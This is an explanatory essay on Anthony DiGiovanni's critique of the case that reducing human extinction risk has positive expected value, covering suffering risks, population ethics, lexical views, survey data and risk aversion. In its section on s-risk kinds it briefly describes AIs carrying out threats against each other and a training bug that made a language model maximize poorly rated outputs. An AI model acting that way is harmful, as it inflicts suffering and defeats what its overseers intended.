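# Anthony DiGiovanni's critique of the case for reducing extinction risk

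## What is the dispute, and what did each side argue?

Extinction risk reduction is work that lowers the probability that humanity dies out, for example by making an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war less likely. Few people doubt that such work is good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) found the question less obvious than it looks, but after a long analysis they concluded in favour of the work in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They published the essay on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, which is a movement that tries to find out how people can do the most good with limited money and time. Anthony DiGiovanni replied on the same site in 2021. He argued that a surviving humanity may spread extreme suffering through space, that great happiness elsewhere may not make up for it, and that altruists who care about the far future can find better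 work than preventing extinction.

### Why so much hangs on space

Both sides are longtermists, meaning they hold that how the very long-run future goes is a primary moral concern. If everyone died this century, some eight billion people would lose their lives, but many longtermists think the greater loss would be all the people who would have lived afterwards. Some longtermists adopt a rule nicknamed Maxipok, which tells altruists to maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. That term covers extinction and also any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* criticizes this rule.

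Nobody knows how the long run will go, so the argument uses expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A bet that wins 100 pounds one time in ten and loses 5 pounds the other nine times has an expected value of 10 − 4.50 = 5.50 pounds, although the bettor will usually lose. Civilization's future could likewise have positive expected value even if most possible outcomes are bad, provided that a few are good enough.

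Space colonization, the spread of a civilization or its machines beyond Earth, dominates this average because it could produce far more minds than Earth could support. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. Many of these would be digital minds, sentient beings that run on a computer, if such beings are possible. If there is only a one-in-a-million chance that posthumans, the technologically advanced descendants of humanity, ever fill the surroundings of one star that densely, the expected number of minds is still 10¹⁹. By comparison, ten billion people at a time on Earth for another 500 million years, each living to eighty, come to about 6 × 10¹⁶ lives, less than a hundredth as many. An Earth-bound future would therefore add little to the average even if it were the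 most likely one. Brauner and Grosse-Holz discuss that future in an appendix, and everywhere else they take "a future with humanity" to mean one with space colonization.

### Risks of astronomical suffering

The same multiplication applies to suffering. In *Risks of astronomical future suffering*, Tomasik (2011) argued that space colonization would probably increase total suffering. He advised working to make an intergalactic future good if it happens, rather than trying to bring it about. He did not propose opposing humanity's spread into the cosmos, because many people care about it.

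DiGiovanni was worried about suffering risks, or s-risks. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor gave the standard definition in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), which describes s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts, where "significant" means relative to all the future suffering one expects and could influence. Sotala and Gloor instead require severe suffering that vastly exceeds everything Earth has seen so far. On either definition, a mostly happy future can contain an s-risk. Althaus and Gloor give the example of an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones. This event counts as an s-risk even though only about one being in ten billion is unhappy and the future has lost hardly any of its potential. Knutsson's *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*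 (2025) confirms that writers on the subject generally include such mixed outcomes.

Two years after the critique, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni followed a scheme of Tobias Baumann's and sorted the possible causes of suffering on that scale into three kinds.

- Incidental s-risks are side effects. Slaveholders mostly wanted labour rather than pain, and future powers might likewise force vast numbers of digital minds to do their computing, run simulations of evolution detailed enough to contain suffering animals, or seed other planets with wildlife.
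- Agential s-risks come from someone who intends the harm, such as a sadistic ruler with advanced technology, or an AI that carries out threats in a conflict with another AI. A training error could also flip an AI's goal into its opposite. OpenAI once meant to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, and a bug made the model maximize them.
- Natural s-risks need no agent at all. Animals on other planets may be starving and sick, as wild animals on Earth are, and a civilization able to help them may not bother.

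DiGiovanni notes that if humans survive, descendants who settle space could relieve natural suffering beyond Earth, but would also be in a position to cause suffering of the other two kinds. Gloor had made a similar distinction between s-risks "by action" and "by omission". In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor (2018) judged s-risks by action more plausible, since the observable universe looks empty and there may be nobody out there to rescue.

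Whether all this counts against survival depends on how one weighs suffering. On the symmetric total view, a world's value is its total happiness minus its total suffering, with both weighted equally. Suffering-focused views give preventing some or all suffering more moral weight than creating happiness. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets over the possible futures. They write that it is good by one's own values only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering exceeds one's exchange rate, the amount of happiness one thinks it takes to counterbalance a unit of suffering. Someone who expects 100 units of happiness for each unit of suffering should therefore favor preventing extinction if their exchange rate is 10 to 1, but not if it is 1,000 to 1. On a lexical view, no amount of a lesser good can outweigh a sufficiently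 bad harm, so the worst suffering has no finite exchange rate and no ratio is high enough.

Althaus and Gloor conceded that they thought the expected ratio of happiness to suffering was greater than one, and plausibly quite a bit greater, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. They objected to the figure of 1,000,000 to 1 that some prominent effective altruists had given them in private, because such a lopsided forecast would need enormous evidence. They also pointed out that most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely, very good scenarios, so the median future is less likely to be positive than the average.

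Sotala and Gloor added an argument from individual lives. Most people think some fates are worse than death. In one survey of severely ill hospital patients, a majority rated being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. Sotala and Gloor inferred that civilizations, too, could meet fates worse than extinction. A superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, could cause such a fate while pursuing some unrelated goal, or it could prevent one. They did not conclude that extinction is preferable to survival. They observed that classical utilitarians might accept astronomical suffering if it came with even more happiness, while others would refuse, and they recommended looking for ways to lower the risk of either extinction or astronomical suffering without raising the other.

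### The case that Brauner and Grosse-Holz made

Brauner and Grosse-Holz start from two assumptions: that it matters morally what happens in the billions of years to come, and that people should aim to satisfy the moral preferences they would hold after idealized reflection. They judge acts by their consequences. For the central part of the argument they also assume that what counts is the welfare of sentient beings, added up, so that each new being with a good life makes the world better and each with a bad life makes it worse. In a footnote they reduce the problem to a subtraction:

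EV(reducing extinction risk) = EV(human space colonization) − EV(human extinction)

In the first part, they estimate the first term on the right. In the second, they ask whether the other term is really zero, and in the third, they consider side effects that the formula leaves out.

They begin the first part by extrapolating from the present, but the result depends on how each creature's welfare is weighted. The future comes out positive if the weight is neuron count, because happy humans dominate, but negative if it is the square root of neuron count, because small wild animals do. So they turn to what future agents will want. Those agents' preferences about others could be parallel to the ones people today would hold on reflection, orthogonal (valuing things people today are neutral about), or anti-parallel (valuing exactly what people today think makes an outcome worse, above all suffering).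 They argue that exactly opposite preferences are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Even the paperclip maximizer, the stock example of an unaligned AI (a powerful AI whose goals do not match human values), has no particular aversion to flourishing life, just as people have none to paperclips. They conclude that powerful agents will spend far more on making good things than on making bad ones.

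Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that their argument is weakest on harm that nobody wants. Factory farming, for example, exists because people like meat, and it may well harm animals more than it benefits humans. They reply that minds built for bliss could gain far more welfare per unit of resources than sentient "tools" lose as a by-product of their work, so a little benevolence could outweigh a lot of indifference, though they do not claim to be certain of this. They conclude that human space colonization has positive expected value on "the majority, but not overwhelming majority" of views on which welfare matters, and negative expected value only on relatively strongly suffering-focused ones. They put little weight on the hope that wiser descendants could decide against colonizing space, because the worst futures are those controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would not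 refrain from colonizing.

The second part is aimed mainly at pessimists. The universe may not stay empty if humanity disappears, because another species could evolve a technological civilization in the hundreds of millions of years that Earth has left, extraterrestrials could arrive, or the AI that killed humanity could spread. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect the values of such successors to be further from ours than our descendants' values would be. Someone who dislikes the prospect of human colonization should then dislike theirs more, and human extinction may not end suffering. Posthumans might also discover that the universe already contains suffering, or some other evil nobody has thought of yet, and relieve it. The strength of both points depends on numerical estimates that DiGiovanni disputes.

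Brauner and Grosse-Holz's last argument is that work to prevent extinction has good side effects. A pandemic or a nuclear war is much more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than to kill everyone. Work to prevent extinction from these causes also prevents these smaller catastrophes, after which survivors might develop dangerous technology in an arms race or rebuild with worse values. It often promotes international coordination and peace, which Brauner and Grosse-Holz think are good on nearly any view.

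They conclude that work against extinction from causes other than AI "seems robustly positive" in expected value from many, but not all, consequentialist perspectives. To find the low end of the range, they construct the most sceptical view they can, one that is strongly suffering-focused, held with confidence, and so unusual that reflective future altruists would sometimes do the opposite of what it recommends. On this view, targeted work against extinction looks "somewhat unexciting or neutral, with high uncertainty". The exception is preventing extinction by unaligned AI, which they think is probably good even on this view, since the AI would also colonize space.

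Reducing extinction risk may be worse than neutral on suffering-focused views, to judge by the three writers with such views whom Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote in a footnote. Gloor calls efforts against extinction, except AI alignment, unpromising for views like his, and adds that some "may even be negative". Tomasik once hoped that preventing catastrophes would reduce suffering by preventing chaos and conflict. He gave up that hope because some catastrophes, such as an attack with engineered pathogens, have a real chance of killing everyone relative to their chance of causing only mayhem, and he stopped supporting work on existential risks other than AI. Only David Pearce leans the other way. He writes that only humans or their successors could ever phase out the cruelties of the rest of nature, though a negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering, might naively welcome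 human extinction. Rather than "robustly positive", Brauner and Grosse-Holz's fair summary of the three is that they agree the value of reducing extinction risk is unclear from a purely suffering-focused standpoint.

### What DiGiovanni claims and what he concedes

DiGiovanni is a suffering-focused AI safety researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, the organization that published Althaus and Gloor's essay. He argues that the expected value of reducing extinction risk is not robustly positive, so other longtermist work is more promising, notably reducing s-risks and changing the future's trajectory for the better. A person could accept that the value is not robustly positive and still guess that preventing extinction does more good than harm. DiGiovanni also argues against raising the risk of extinction. His thesis is weaker than cluelessness, the view that we cannot say whether an act's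 total consequences are good, bad or neutral in expectation. He moved towards that view only later.

DiGiovanni accepts both of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's starting assumptions, with the caveat that much depends on what "reflection" involves. Like them, he judges outcomes by the welfare they contain, but he rejects the symmetric total view. Brauner and Grosse-Holz never adopt this view by name. DiGiovanni infers it from their rule that new beings with positive welfare make the world better, and from their remark that human welfare looks positive because most people feel more good emotions than bad. The inference fits the first part of their essay better than the rest, since they include the arguments about other colonizers and existing suffering largely for readers who give suffering more weight. DiGiovanni's main objection to symmetry is that it leads to the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which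 says that a world of flawless lives can be worse than one with enormous agony and enough barely good lives.

DiGiovanni concedes that Brauner and Grosse-Holz's conclusion "appears likely" on utilitarian views, such as classical utilitarianism, that recognize a single source of value and do not give suffering much more weight than happiness.

Part of his case does not need a suffering-focused premise. Many longtermists believe that value is complex, meaning that a future must satisfy many conditions at once to be really good, and that intense pain is bad enough by itself. A person who holds both beliefs should expect most futures short of the ideal to contain plenty of what they oppose and little of what they want, so the rare ideal futures would have to compensate for the rest. DiGiovanni also appeals to moral uncertainty, which means having to act without knowing which moral view is correct.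 He thinks most effective altruists do not put their highest credence in a strongly suffering-focused view, so for those who hold symmetric views, taking the alternatives seriously should lower their estimate of the value of reducing extinction risk.

The two sides disagree less about what to do than their conclusions suggest. DiGiovanni points out that even if some work has positive expected value, other work may have more. Brauner and Grosse-Holz did not rank extinction risk reduction against other efforts to improve the future. They wanted it to be a key part of the longtermist portfolio alongside those efforts, and suggested that people with very suffering-focused views would probably prefer the other efforts. DiGiovanni wants longtermists who do not start from such views to reconsider as well.

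## Can enough happiness make up for extreme suffering?

### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

DiGiovanni's main objection to the symmetric total view rests on a comparison of two imaginary worlds, which he takes from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. Suppose there is a scale of lifetime welfare on which 0 marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. World 1 contains ten billion people, all at +100, and nobody there ever suffers. World 2 contains a trillion people at −100, whose lives are nothing but agony, and N other people at +0.01, whose lives are barely worth living. The symmetric total view compares the sums:

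World 1: 10¹⁰ × 100 = 10¹²

World 2: 0.01N − (10¹² × 100) = 0.01N − 10¹⁴

World 2 is better once N exceeds 1.01 × 10¹⁶. No matter how good the lives in World 1 are or how many people are tortured in World 2, enough barely good lives would make World 2 better. This is the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Derek Parfit's older Repugnant Conclusion involves no torture and says only that enough barely good lives would be better than a smaller population of excellent ones.

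Giving suffering more weight does not help much. If each unit of suffering counts 1,000 times as much as a unit of happiness, the required N rises to about 10¹⁹, which is still only a millionth of the number of minds that a single star could support, on the estimate that Sotala and Gloor cite. With any finite weight, happiness can still outweigh the suffering at some larger N, which is why DiGiovanni moves to lexical views.

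A different repair gives each additional happy life less and less weight but counts every bad life in full, so the total value of the barely good lives in World 2 can never exceed some ceiling. Baker (2024), in *Non-Archimedean population axiologies*, points out the strange result that a universe can be bad even though every planet in it is good. A population with a vast number of wonderful lives and one slightly bad life seems good overall. But if it is copied on one isolated planet after another, the value of the happy lives approaches its ceiling while the bad lives keep adding up, so the universe eventually becomes bad.

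Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears argued in 2018 that all leading theories that rank populations by welfare imply the Very Repugnant Conclusion. If so, implying it would be a poor reason to reject any one of them. DiGiovanni objects that their list leaves out suffering-focused theories, some of which avoid the conclusion.

DiGiovanni turns his reaction to World 2 into a rule, the Perfection Dominance Principle. Under this principle, a world where everyone's life is superb and nobody suffers at all is no worse than any world containing a great many beings who experience only terrible suffering, regardless of who else lives there. When a reader asked about the formal version, he explained that the suffering beings have lives of pure suffering. Someone who accepts the principle can therefore still approve of creating people who suffer a great deal, as long as each person's happiness outweighs their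 own suffering. The symmetric view is incompatible with the principle because it ranks World 2 above World 1.

People may object to World 2 because trifling pleasures make up for agony there, or because anything does, and only the second objection leads to a suffering-focused view. Someone who objects only to the trifling pleasures can adopt what Thornley, in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*, calls Lexical Totalism. This view gives each life one score for higher goods, such as love, autonomy and meaning, and another for lower goods, such as mild pleasure. It adds up each score across people and compares populations by their lower goods only when their totals for higher goods are equal. Roger Crisp's example of the composer Haydn and an oyster illustrates the view's appeal, since many people would choose Haydn's seventy-seven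 years over an oyster's mild contentment, however long the oyster lived. Nebel, in *Totalism Without Repugnance*, develops a related theory that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion and its counterpart for suffering populations.

Under Lexical Totalism, no number of barely good lives can make up for the suffering in World 2. But if its other inhabitants also live at +100, in higher goods, and the tortured are at −100 on the same measure, World 2 is again better once there are more than 1.01 × 10¹² of these happy people, about one for each person in agony. DiGiovanni notes that views of this kind still violate the Perfection Dominance Principle, but concedes that this may bother readers less if they objected to the triviality of the good lives. The Very Repugnant Conclusion therefore cannot support the full principle by itself.

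### Arrhenius's theorems

Arrhenius also proved six theorems, each showing that no ranking of populations can satisfy all of a short list of conditions that seem hard to deny individually. DiGiovanni relies on one of these theorems. Symmetric views reject the condition that adding enough excellent lives to a population is at least as good as adding any number of barely good ones. Suffering-focused views reject the condition that large enough gains for others can make up for a slight loss to one person. Since both conditions are plausible, he thinks people should be very unsure which kind of view is right.

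Michael St. Jules, commenting on the critique, pointed out that the theorems assume that finitely many slight steps lead from a very good life to a very bad one. People who hold lexical views can deny this, because if no slight change adds or removes any love or autonomy, no series of slight changes will either. Thornley shows that without this assumption, Lexical Totalism meets every condition in four of the theorems, and the other two rely on a condition that is no longer compelling. St. Jules added that some of the conditions may appeal only to people who already think that populations can be valued piece by piece.

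Thornley then reworks the theorems, replacing certain losses with risks. Suppose one person's risk of a debilitating harm rises by 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A coin with that chance of landing heads, flipped a million times every millisecond since the Big Bang, would have less than a 10⁻⁷³ chance of landing heads even once. Surely lifting enough other people from barely good lives to very good ones could make up for so small a risk. But anyone who accepts that trade 10¹⁰⁰ times in a row has accepted the harm for certain. Lexical views do not escape this version, so the uncertainty DiGiovanni describes applies to them too.

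### The case for a lexical view of suffering

DiGiovanni finds a lexical view of suffering plausible, on which only suffering above some intensity can't be made up for by any amount of happiness. A familiar objection starts from many philosophers' doubt that the boundaries between persons matter much morally. If they don't, a principle against great suffering should apply even when the suffering is spread over countless beings who each feel a single pinprick, and it is far from clear that such a world must be bad. DiGiovanni answers that views which simply add everything up have equally odd implications about happiness, since they let the faint pleasure of beings who exist for only an instant outweigh agony. He also need not add everything up, because on a lexical view pinpricks never add up to suffering above the threshold. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson* gives the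 same answer to the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, whose counterexample has some negative utilitarians preferring torture to many pinpricks.

That answer needs a threshold, and Baker argues against one using a sequence of lives that contain nothing but pain, from a long life of agony to one second of barely noticeable pain. Each life is either half a second shorter than the one before or very slightly less painful. If enough lives of agony are worse than any number of the last kind, then the sequence must include two neighbouring lives where no number of the milder life is worse than even one of the harsher. Baker finds this incredible, because ten billion lives that are terrible but not quite hellish would surely be worse than one hellish life.

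DiGiovanni is suspicious of the step-by-step reasoning itself. He notes that it has the same form as arguments for trading a safe good for ever smaller chances of ever larger goods, which many people reject. Thornley argues in *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology* that views without lexical thresholds face a closely analogous problem. So the sequence counts against lexical views, but less decisively than it first seems to.

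There is also a positive argument for a lexical view, which Mogensen set out in *The weight of suffering* (2022) without endorsing its conclusion. He assumes that any two populations are comparable, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people who are the same in both outcomes make no difference to which is better. He then adds two premises:

- Some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
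- However many good lives one adds to a world, adding enough lives that are not worth living as well makes the whole addition a change for the worse.

The premise about torture implies that a single tortured life is worse than any number of barely bad lives. If it were no worse than some number k of them, then ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten billion times k barely bad ones, which contradicts the premise. For any number of blissful lives, some number of barely bad lives would more than cancel the gain from adding them. One tortured life is worse than all of those barely bad lives, so it would more than cancel the gain too.

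Mogensen thinks the biggest problem with this conclusion is that it seems to make human extinction desirable, since the future will almost certainly contain at least one such life. One might avoid this by setting the threshold at suffering so extreme that perhaps nobody will ever experience it. Dropping the assumption that all populations are comparable does not help much. The argument then requires ten billion tortured lives instead of one, but Mogensen cites an estimate of 10²⁸ for the expected number of future people. He thinks the serious ways to avoid the conclusion are to accept that enough barely bad lives would be worse than ten billion tortured ones, or to hold that some lives are good enough to justify any number of barely bad ones.

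A ranking of outcomes does not by itself determine what anyone should do, and some philosophers believe humanity is worth preserving for reasons other than people's welfare. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, doubts that appealing to such reasons helps. He thinks extinction would clearly be better if every future life would be miserable. So anyone who thinks humanity has value beyond people's welfare must either let that value outweigh some amount of misery or restrict it arbitrarily to futures where people do well.

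In discussing whether the lexical conclusion is plausible in its own right, DiGiovanni quotes Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov, who asks whether one would build universal happiness on the torture of a single child. Mogensen discusses Ursula Le Guin's similar story about Omelas, a joyful city whose happiness depends on one child's misery. He suspects that readers object to using the child, which does not mean that they think the outcome is bad overall. His own objection fades when he imagines that the child lives in a far-off country and that the city's happiness does not depend on her misery, but that rescuing her would destroy that happiness. Baker likewise thinks that ten trillion wonderful lives and one hellish life would be good overall.

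Lexical views also have trouble with small probabilities. If extreme suffering takes absolute priority, a near-utopia with a one-in-a-trillion chance of one agonized life is worse than a mediocre world without that chance. DiGiovanni replies that symmetric views have a similar problem, since they imply that a world full of pure agony is better than a perfect one if it adds a tiny chance of a brief but sufficiently intense joy. The parallel is incomplete because, on a symmetric view, the joy must become greater as its probability shrinks, so a limit on how good an experience can be would block the result. On a strict lexical view, the same agony takes priority however unlikely it is. Since every real choice carries some chance of extreme suffering, happiness would hardly ever affect a decision.

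### How far to trust intuitions

Critics of suffering-focused views often blame scope neglect, the failure to feel the difference between large numbers. Nobody can picture 10¹⁶ happy lives, so perhaps we underrate them. DiGiovanni accepts that this is some reason for doubt, but he thinks it is sometimes right to ignore scale. It seems defensible to refuse an hour of torture even if it would create 10¹⁰⁰ beautiful planets that nobody will ever see. He also lists biases that could make people too ready to accept suffering for the sake of happiness:

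- Evolution favours creatures who think their lives worth living, and cultures that discourage having children tend to die out.
- The pleasures for which people put up with suffering in everyday life often prevent or relieve other suffering, so people may mistake their usefulness for value of their own.
- Strongly suffering-focused views sound ungrateful or gloomy, which makes them awkward to hold.
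- Contentment without highs or lows looks dull from outside, even though a contented person lacks nothing.
- People may favour humanity's survival because it is the status quo. They might not think it wrong to leave an empty world empty.

In a footnote, DiGiovanni admits two biases in favour of his view. Humans have so far felt deeper suffering than happiness, so they may underestimate the joys that future technology could make possible. Some thought experiments also compare an act with an omission, such as having a miserable child versus not having a happy one, which can make the suffering seem worse than it is.

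The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* responds to the point about unknown joys by asking why happiness should count as the opposite of suffering. It defends the view that no experience is better than a wholly undisturbed state of mind. People who think joy is good in itself will not accept that premise, so the reply mostly shifts the disagreement to whether the premise is true. DiGiovanni makes a more modest point about biases. If people would have an intuition whether or not it was correct, the fact that they have it is weak evidence for it, and this applies to intuitions on both sides.

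Surveys can at least show which intuitions are common. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked 474 Americans to imagine a world of 1,000 people in which some constantly feel as if they are falling in love and the rest as if they are being tortured. On average, participants said about 76% of the people would have to be happy for this world to be better than no world at all, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one. The answers were almost the same when the question was about happy and unhappy time within each life.

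This asymmetry looks mild and far from a lexical view, but it may arise only because torture is more intense than falling in love. In a follow-up with 356 participants, the researchers therefore used a scale from −100 to +100. Participants still required 72% happy people when both states were extreme and 65% when both were mild. When mild happiness had to make up for extreme suffering, the figure rose only to 82%. If mild means about +1 and extreme about −100, even the symmetric view requires more than 99%. Participants seem to have counted people more than they multiplied intensities, so it is hard to infer from their answers how much happiness they think makes up for a given amount of suffering.

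Other questions gave different results. In a pilot described in the paper's supplementary materials, the median participant wanted 1,000 happy people for every 10 who suffered before pressing a button to create a world. Caviola and colleagues also describe an older pilot by Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, with only 14 participants. In one version, participants could give one person a minute of intense pain in order to give others a minute of similarly intense pleasure. All but one said that no number of others would be enough. Those answers sound lexical, but the question asks people to inflict the pain themselves, which can cause the confusion between acts and omissions that DiGiovanni warns about.

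The philosopher William MacAskill cites the 2022 survey for the opposite finding, that participants were as positive about adding a happy person as negative about adding an unhappy one. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* objects that this summary fits only one of the survey's questions. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* argues that even the weak asymmetry favours a focus on the worst futures. That argument does not extend to whether survival is good, because someone who needs three units of happiness to make up for one of suffering should still welcome a future with ten times as much happiness as suffering.

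The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, had two experts evaluate the survey. Reinstein reports in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022* that one of them, Stijn Bruers, suggested also asking how many unhappy people would make a world "overall negative". If participants again required a large majority, this time of unhappy people, the 76% would reflect the wording rather than a greater weight on suffering. The other evaluator doubted that an average of conflicting moral positions represents anyone's view. In one of the later studies, fewer than half of the participants recognized that two populations had equal total happiness. Reinstein looked for follow-up research and found none.

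### Moral uncertainty

Neither argument nor surveys settle the matter, so moral uncertainty remains. A common way to handle it is to multiply an option's value under each view by one's credence in that view, then add the results. Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord showed in 2017 that the total view tends to determine the result of this calculation when populations are huge. Under that view, the total value of space settlement grows without limit as settlements are added, while under the rival views they considered, the disvalue of settlement has a ceiling. Suppose someone has 1% credence in the total view, with each settlement worth one unit, and 99% credence in a rival view under which the total disvalue of settlement never exceeds 1,000 units. Beyond 99,000 settlements, the calculation favors settlement.

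DiGiovanni expects some longtermists to use this result against suffering-focused views, and replies that these can also be total views, since they can add up suffering without limit. Suppose each settlement contains 10 units of happiness and 2 of suffering. Each is worth +8 on the symmetric view, but 10 − 200 = −190 on a view that counts suffering 100 times as much as happiness. Anyone with more than about 4% credence in the second view should then oppose settlement, however many settlements there are.

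The 4% depends on how one compares the two theories, however. It is based on their agreeing about the value of happiness and disagreeing about suffering. If they instead agree about suffering, and the suffering-focused view gives happiness a hundredth of the usual weight, a settlement is worth 0.1 − 2 = −1.9 on that view, and the required credence rises to about 81%. DiGiovanni acknowledges that nobody knows how to make such comparisons correctly when one of the views is lexical. He also declines to say that extreme suffering should dominate however little credence one gives to strongly suffering-focused views, since few consequentialists would let a tiny credence in absolute moral prohibitions determine all their decisions. His reply therefore counters an argument from sheer size, but it doesn't show that uncertainty favours his side.

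DiGiovanni does think moral uncertainty supports giving suffering at least slightly more weight than happiness. MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord observe that some reasonable moral views give relieving suffering more weight than promoting happiness, and others give them equal weight, but none gives relieving suffering less. Averaging over these views therefore puts some extra weight on suffering.

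It is harder to tell whether moral views that do not judge acts by their consequences favor preserving humanity. Ord argues that letting humanity die out would squander what past generations handed down. DiGiovanni answers that descendants may refuse an inheritance that comes with too much risk of misery, and that they may owe more to the victims of past atrocities than to the hopes of past generations. He also thinks appeals to virtue could support either side, since preserving humanity might be loving and prudent, or reckless and unfair to those who would suffer most.

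### Aversion to risk

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) questions longtermists' use of expected value, and his objection does not require suffering to count for more than happiness. Most people think it is permissible to prefer a guaranteed 30 units of something good to a coin flip between 100 units and nothing, even though the coin flip averages 50. Someone with that preference gives bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would.

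Pettigrew's model has four possible futures, with value measured in years of extremely happy human life:

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donation that lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and raises the probabilities of the other outcomes in proportion, adds about a billion units of expected value because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one.

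Suppose a risk-averse person squares the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome. The coin flip is then worth only 25, which fits the ordinary preference for a sure 30. In the model, the weight on the long happy future falls to 10⁻¹⁰, while the weight on the long miserable one rises to about 2 × 10⁻⁷, which is 2,000 times the weight on the happy one. The donation now makes things worse, because it makes the miserable future slightly more likely.

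Pettigrew considers whether the attitude to risk that counts should be the chooser's or some combination of the attitudes of everyone affected. He is agnostic about the conclusion and expects many readers to treat it as a reason to reject the longtermists' theory of value or their consequentialism. The result depends heavily on how unlikely the happy future is. If its probability were one in a thousand, the same squaring rule would favour the donation.

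## Would a surviving humanity cause more suffering than it relieves?

Pettigrew's result depends on how likely the happy and the miserable futures are. The value of survival in general also depends on this, except on a strict lexical view. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, like DiGiovanni, estimate these probabilities partly from the present world and partly from guesses about what powerful descendants would want.

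### If the future resembled the present

Brauner and Grosse-Holz first imagine that humanity spreads into space much as it is now, with farms and wildlife. They count human lives as good on average and the lives of factory-farmed animals as probably bad. Wild animals' lives may be bad too, since most are small and die young and painfully.

The total then depends on how much a person counts compared with an insect. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a small insect's has perhaps 100,000. One human matters as much as 860,000 such insects if welfare counts in proportion to the number of neurons, but only as much as about 930 if it counts in proportion to the square root of the number of neurons. This difference explains why Brauner and Grosse-Holz's result changes from positive to negative when they switch to the square root.

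Even the positive result depends on assumptions about how many insects will accompany each settler, how good or bad the insects' lives are, and whether people will ever improve them. These assumptions matter because Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite estimates of between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders for every living human, and at those ratios the insects would outweigh the people even if each were weighted by neuron count. The model's makers have little confidence in these assumptions and say that changing them could make the result negative.

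DiGiovanni agrees that the present is a poor guide to the future, and he expects technology to remove much of today's worst suffering. But he points out that someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to prevent any large new source of human-caused suffering would have been wrong, because factory farming was still to come. He thinks digital minds could be the next case, since people would find it even harder to sympathize with them than with animals.

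Wild animals give people with suffering-focused views one of their better reasons to want humanity to survive. Without humans, animals on Earth would go on starving and falling sick for hundreds of millions of years, whereas humans might one day use biotechnology to help them. DiGiovanni doubts that they would do so by default. Conservationists would resist, governments want forests to store carbon, and even many ethical vegans dislike the idea of intervening in nature. Humans might also carry wildlife to other planets or simulate it on computers. He supposes a 0.0001% chance that they do so on the scale of a million Earths:

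0.000001 × 1,000,000 Earths = 1 Earth

He concludes from this that survival would mean more expected wild-animal suffering than extinction. He considers the guess conservative because our supercluster of galaxies has about 10¹³ stars.

One extra Earth of wildlife in expectation is not enough by itself to make survival worse. If the wild suffering that would remain on Earth after human extinction is 1, and surviving humans remove a share *r* of it and add *s* elsewhere, the total is 1 − *r* + *s*. Survival is then worse only if *s* is greater than *r*. If the new wildlife suffers as much as Earth's and lasts as long, *s* is 1, and survival is worse unless humans end all wild suffering on Earth. If it lasts only a tenth as long, *s* is 0.1, and survival is better as long as humans remove more than a tenth of the suffering on Earth. By the same multiplication, a one-in-a-million chance that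 humans relieve equally bad suffering on a million planets that already have wildlife would exactly cancel DiGiovanni's extra Earth, and nobody has evidence that either chance is larger.

DiGiovanni adds that humans may not need to stay around to help animals if they can leave behind AI systems that do so without suffering themselves. He concedes in a footnote that humanity may have to survive long enough to build these systems.

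### What powerful descendants would want

In their 2018 essay, Brauner and Grosse-Holz are optimistic mainly because they think future agents will seldom value exactly what we oppose. They expect descendants who care about moral reflection to be better at it than we are, with more time, intelligence and philosophy to draw on, and perhaps machines that let one being feel what another's life is like. The values of agents who do not reflect might drift at random, most likely into indifference.

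There is some support for this in existing societies, which have many rules against hurting others and few against helping them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect that if 5% of a society wanted a powerless group to suffer and 95% did not, fewer than 5% would act on that wish, because the majority would pass laws against it.

Their claim that a little benevolence could outweigh a lot of indifference depends on how efficiently a mind could produce bliss. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, only part of that supports conscious experience, and only a small fraction of that part goes into the best moments. A mind designed only for bliss might produce orders of magnitude more happiness from the same energy. Suppose a unit of resources yields 1,000 units of happiness in a blissful mind and 1 unit of suffering in a digital worker. A civilization that devotes 1% of its resources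 to bliss and 99% to workers then produces about ten times as much happiness as suffering. But the same civilization is bad on a view that gives suffering a hundred times as much weight as happiness, so DiGiovanni says the argument fails if suffering gets enough extra weight.

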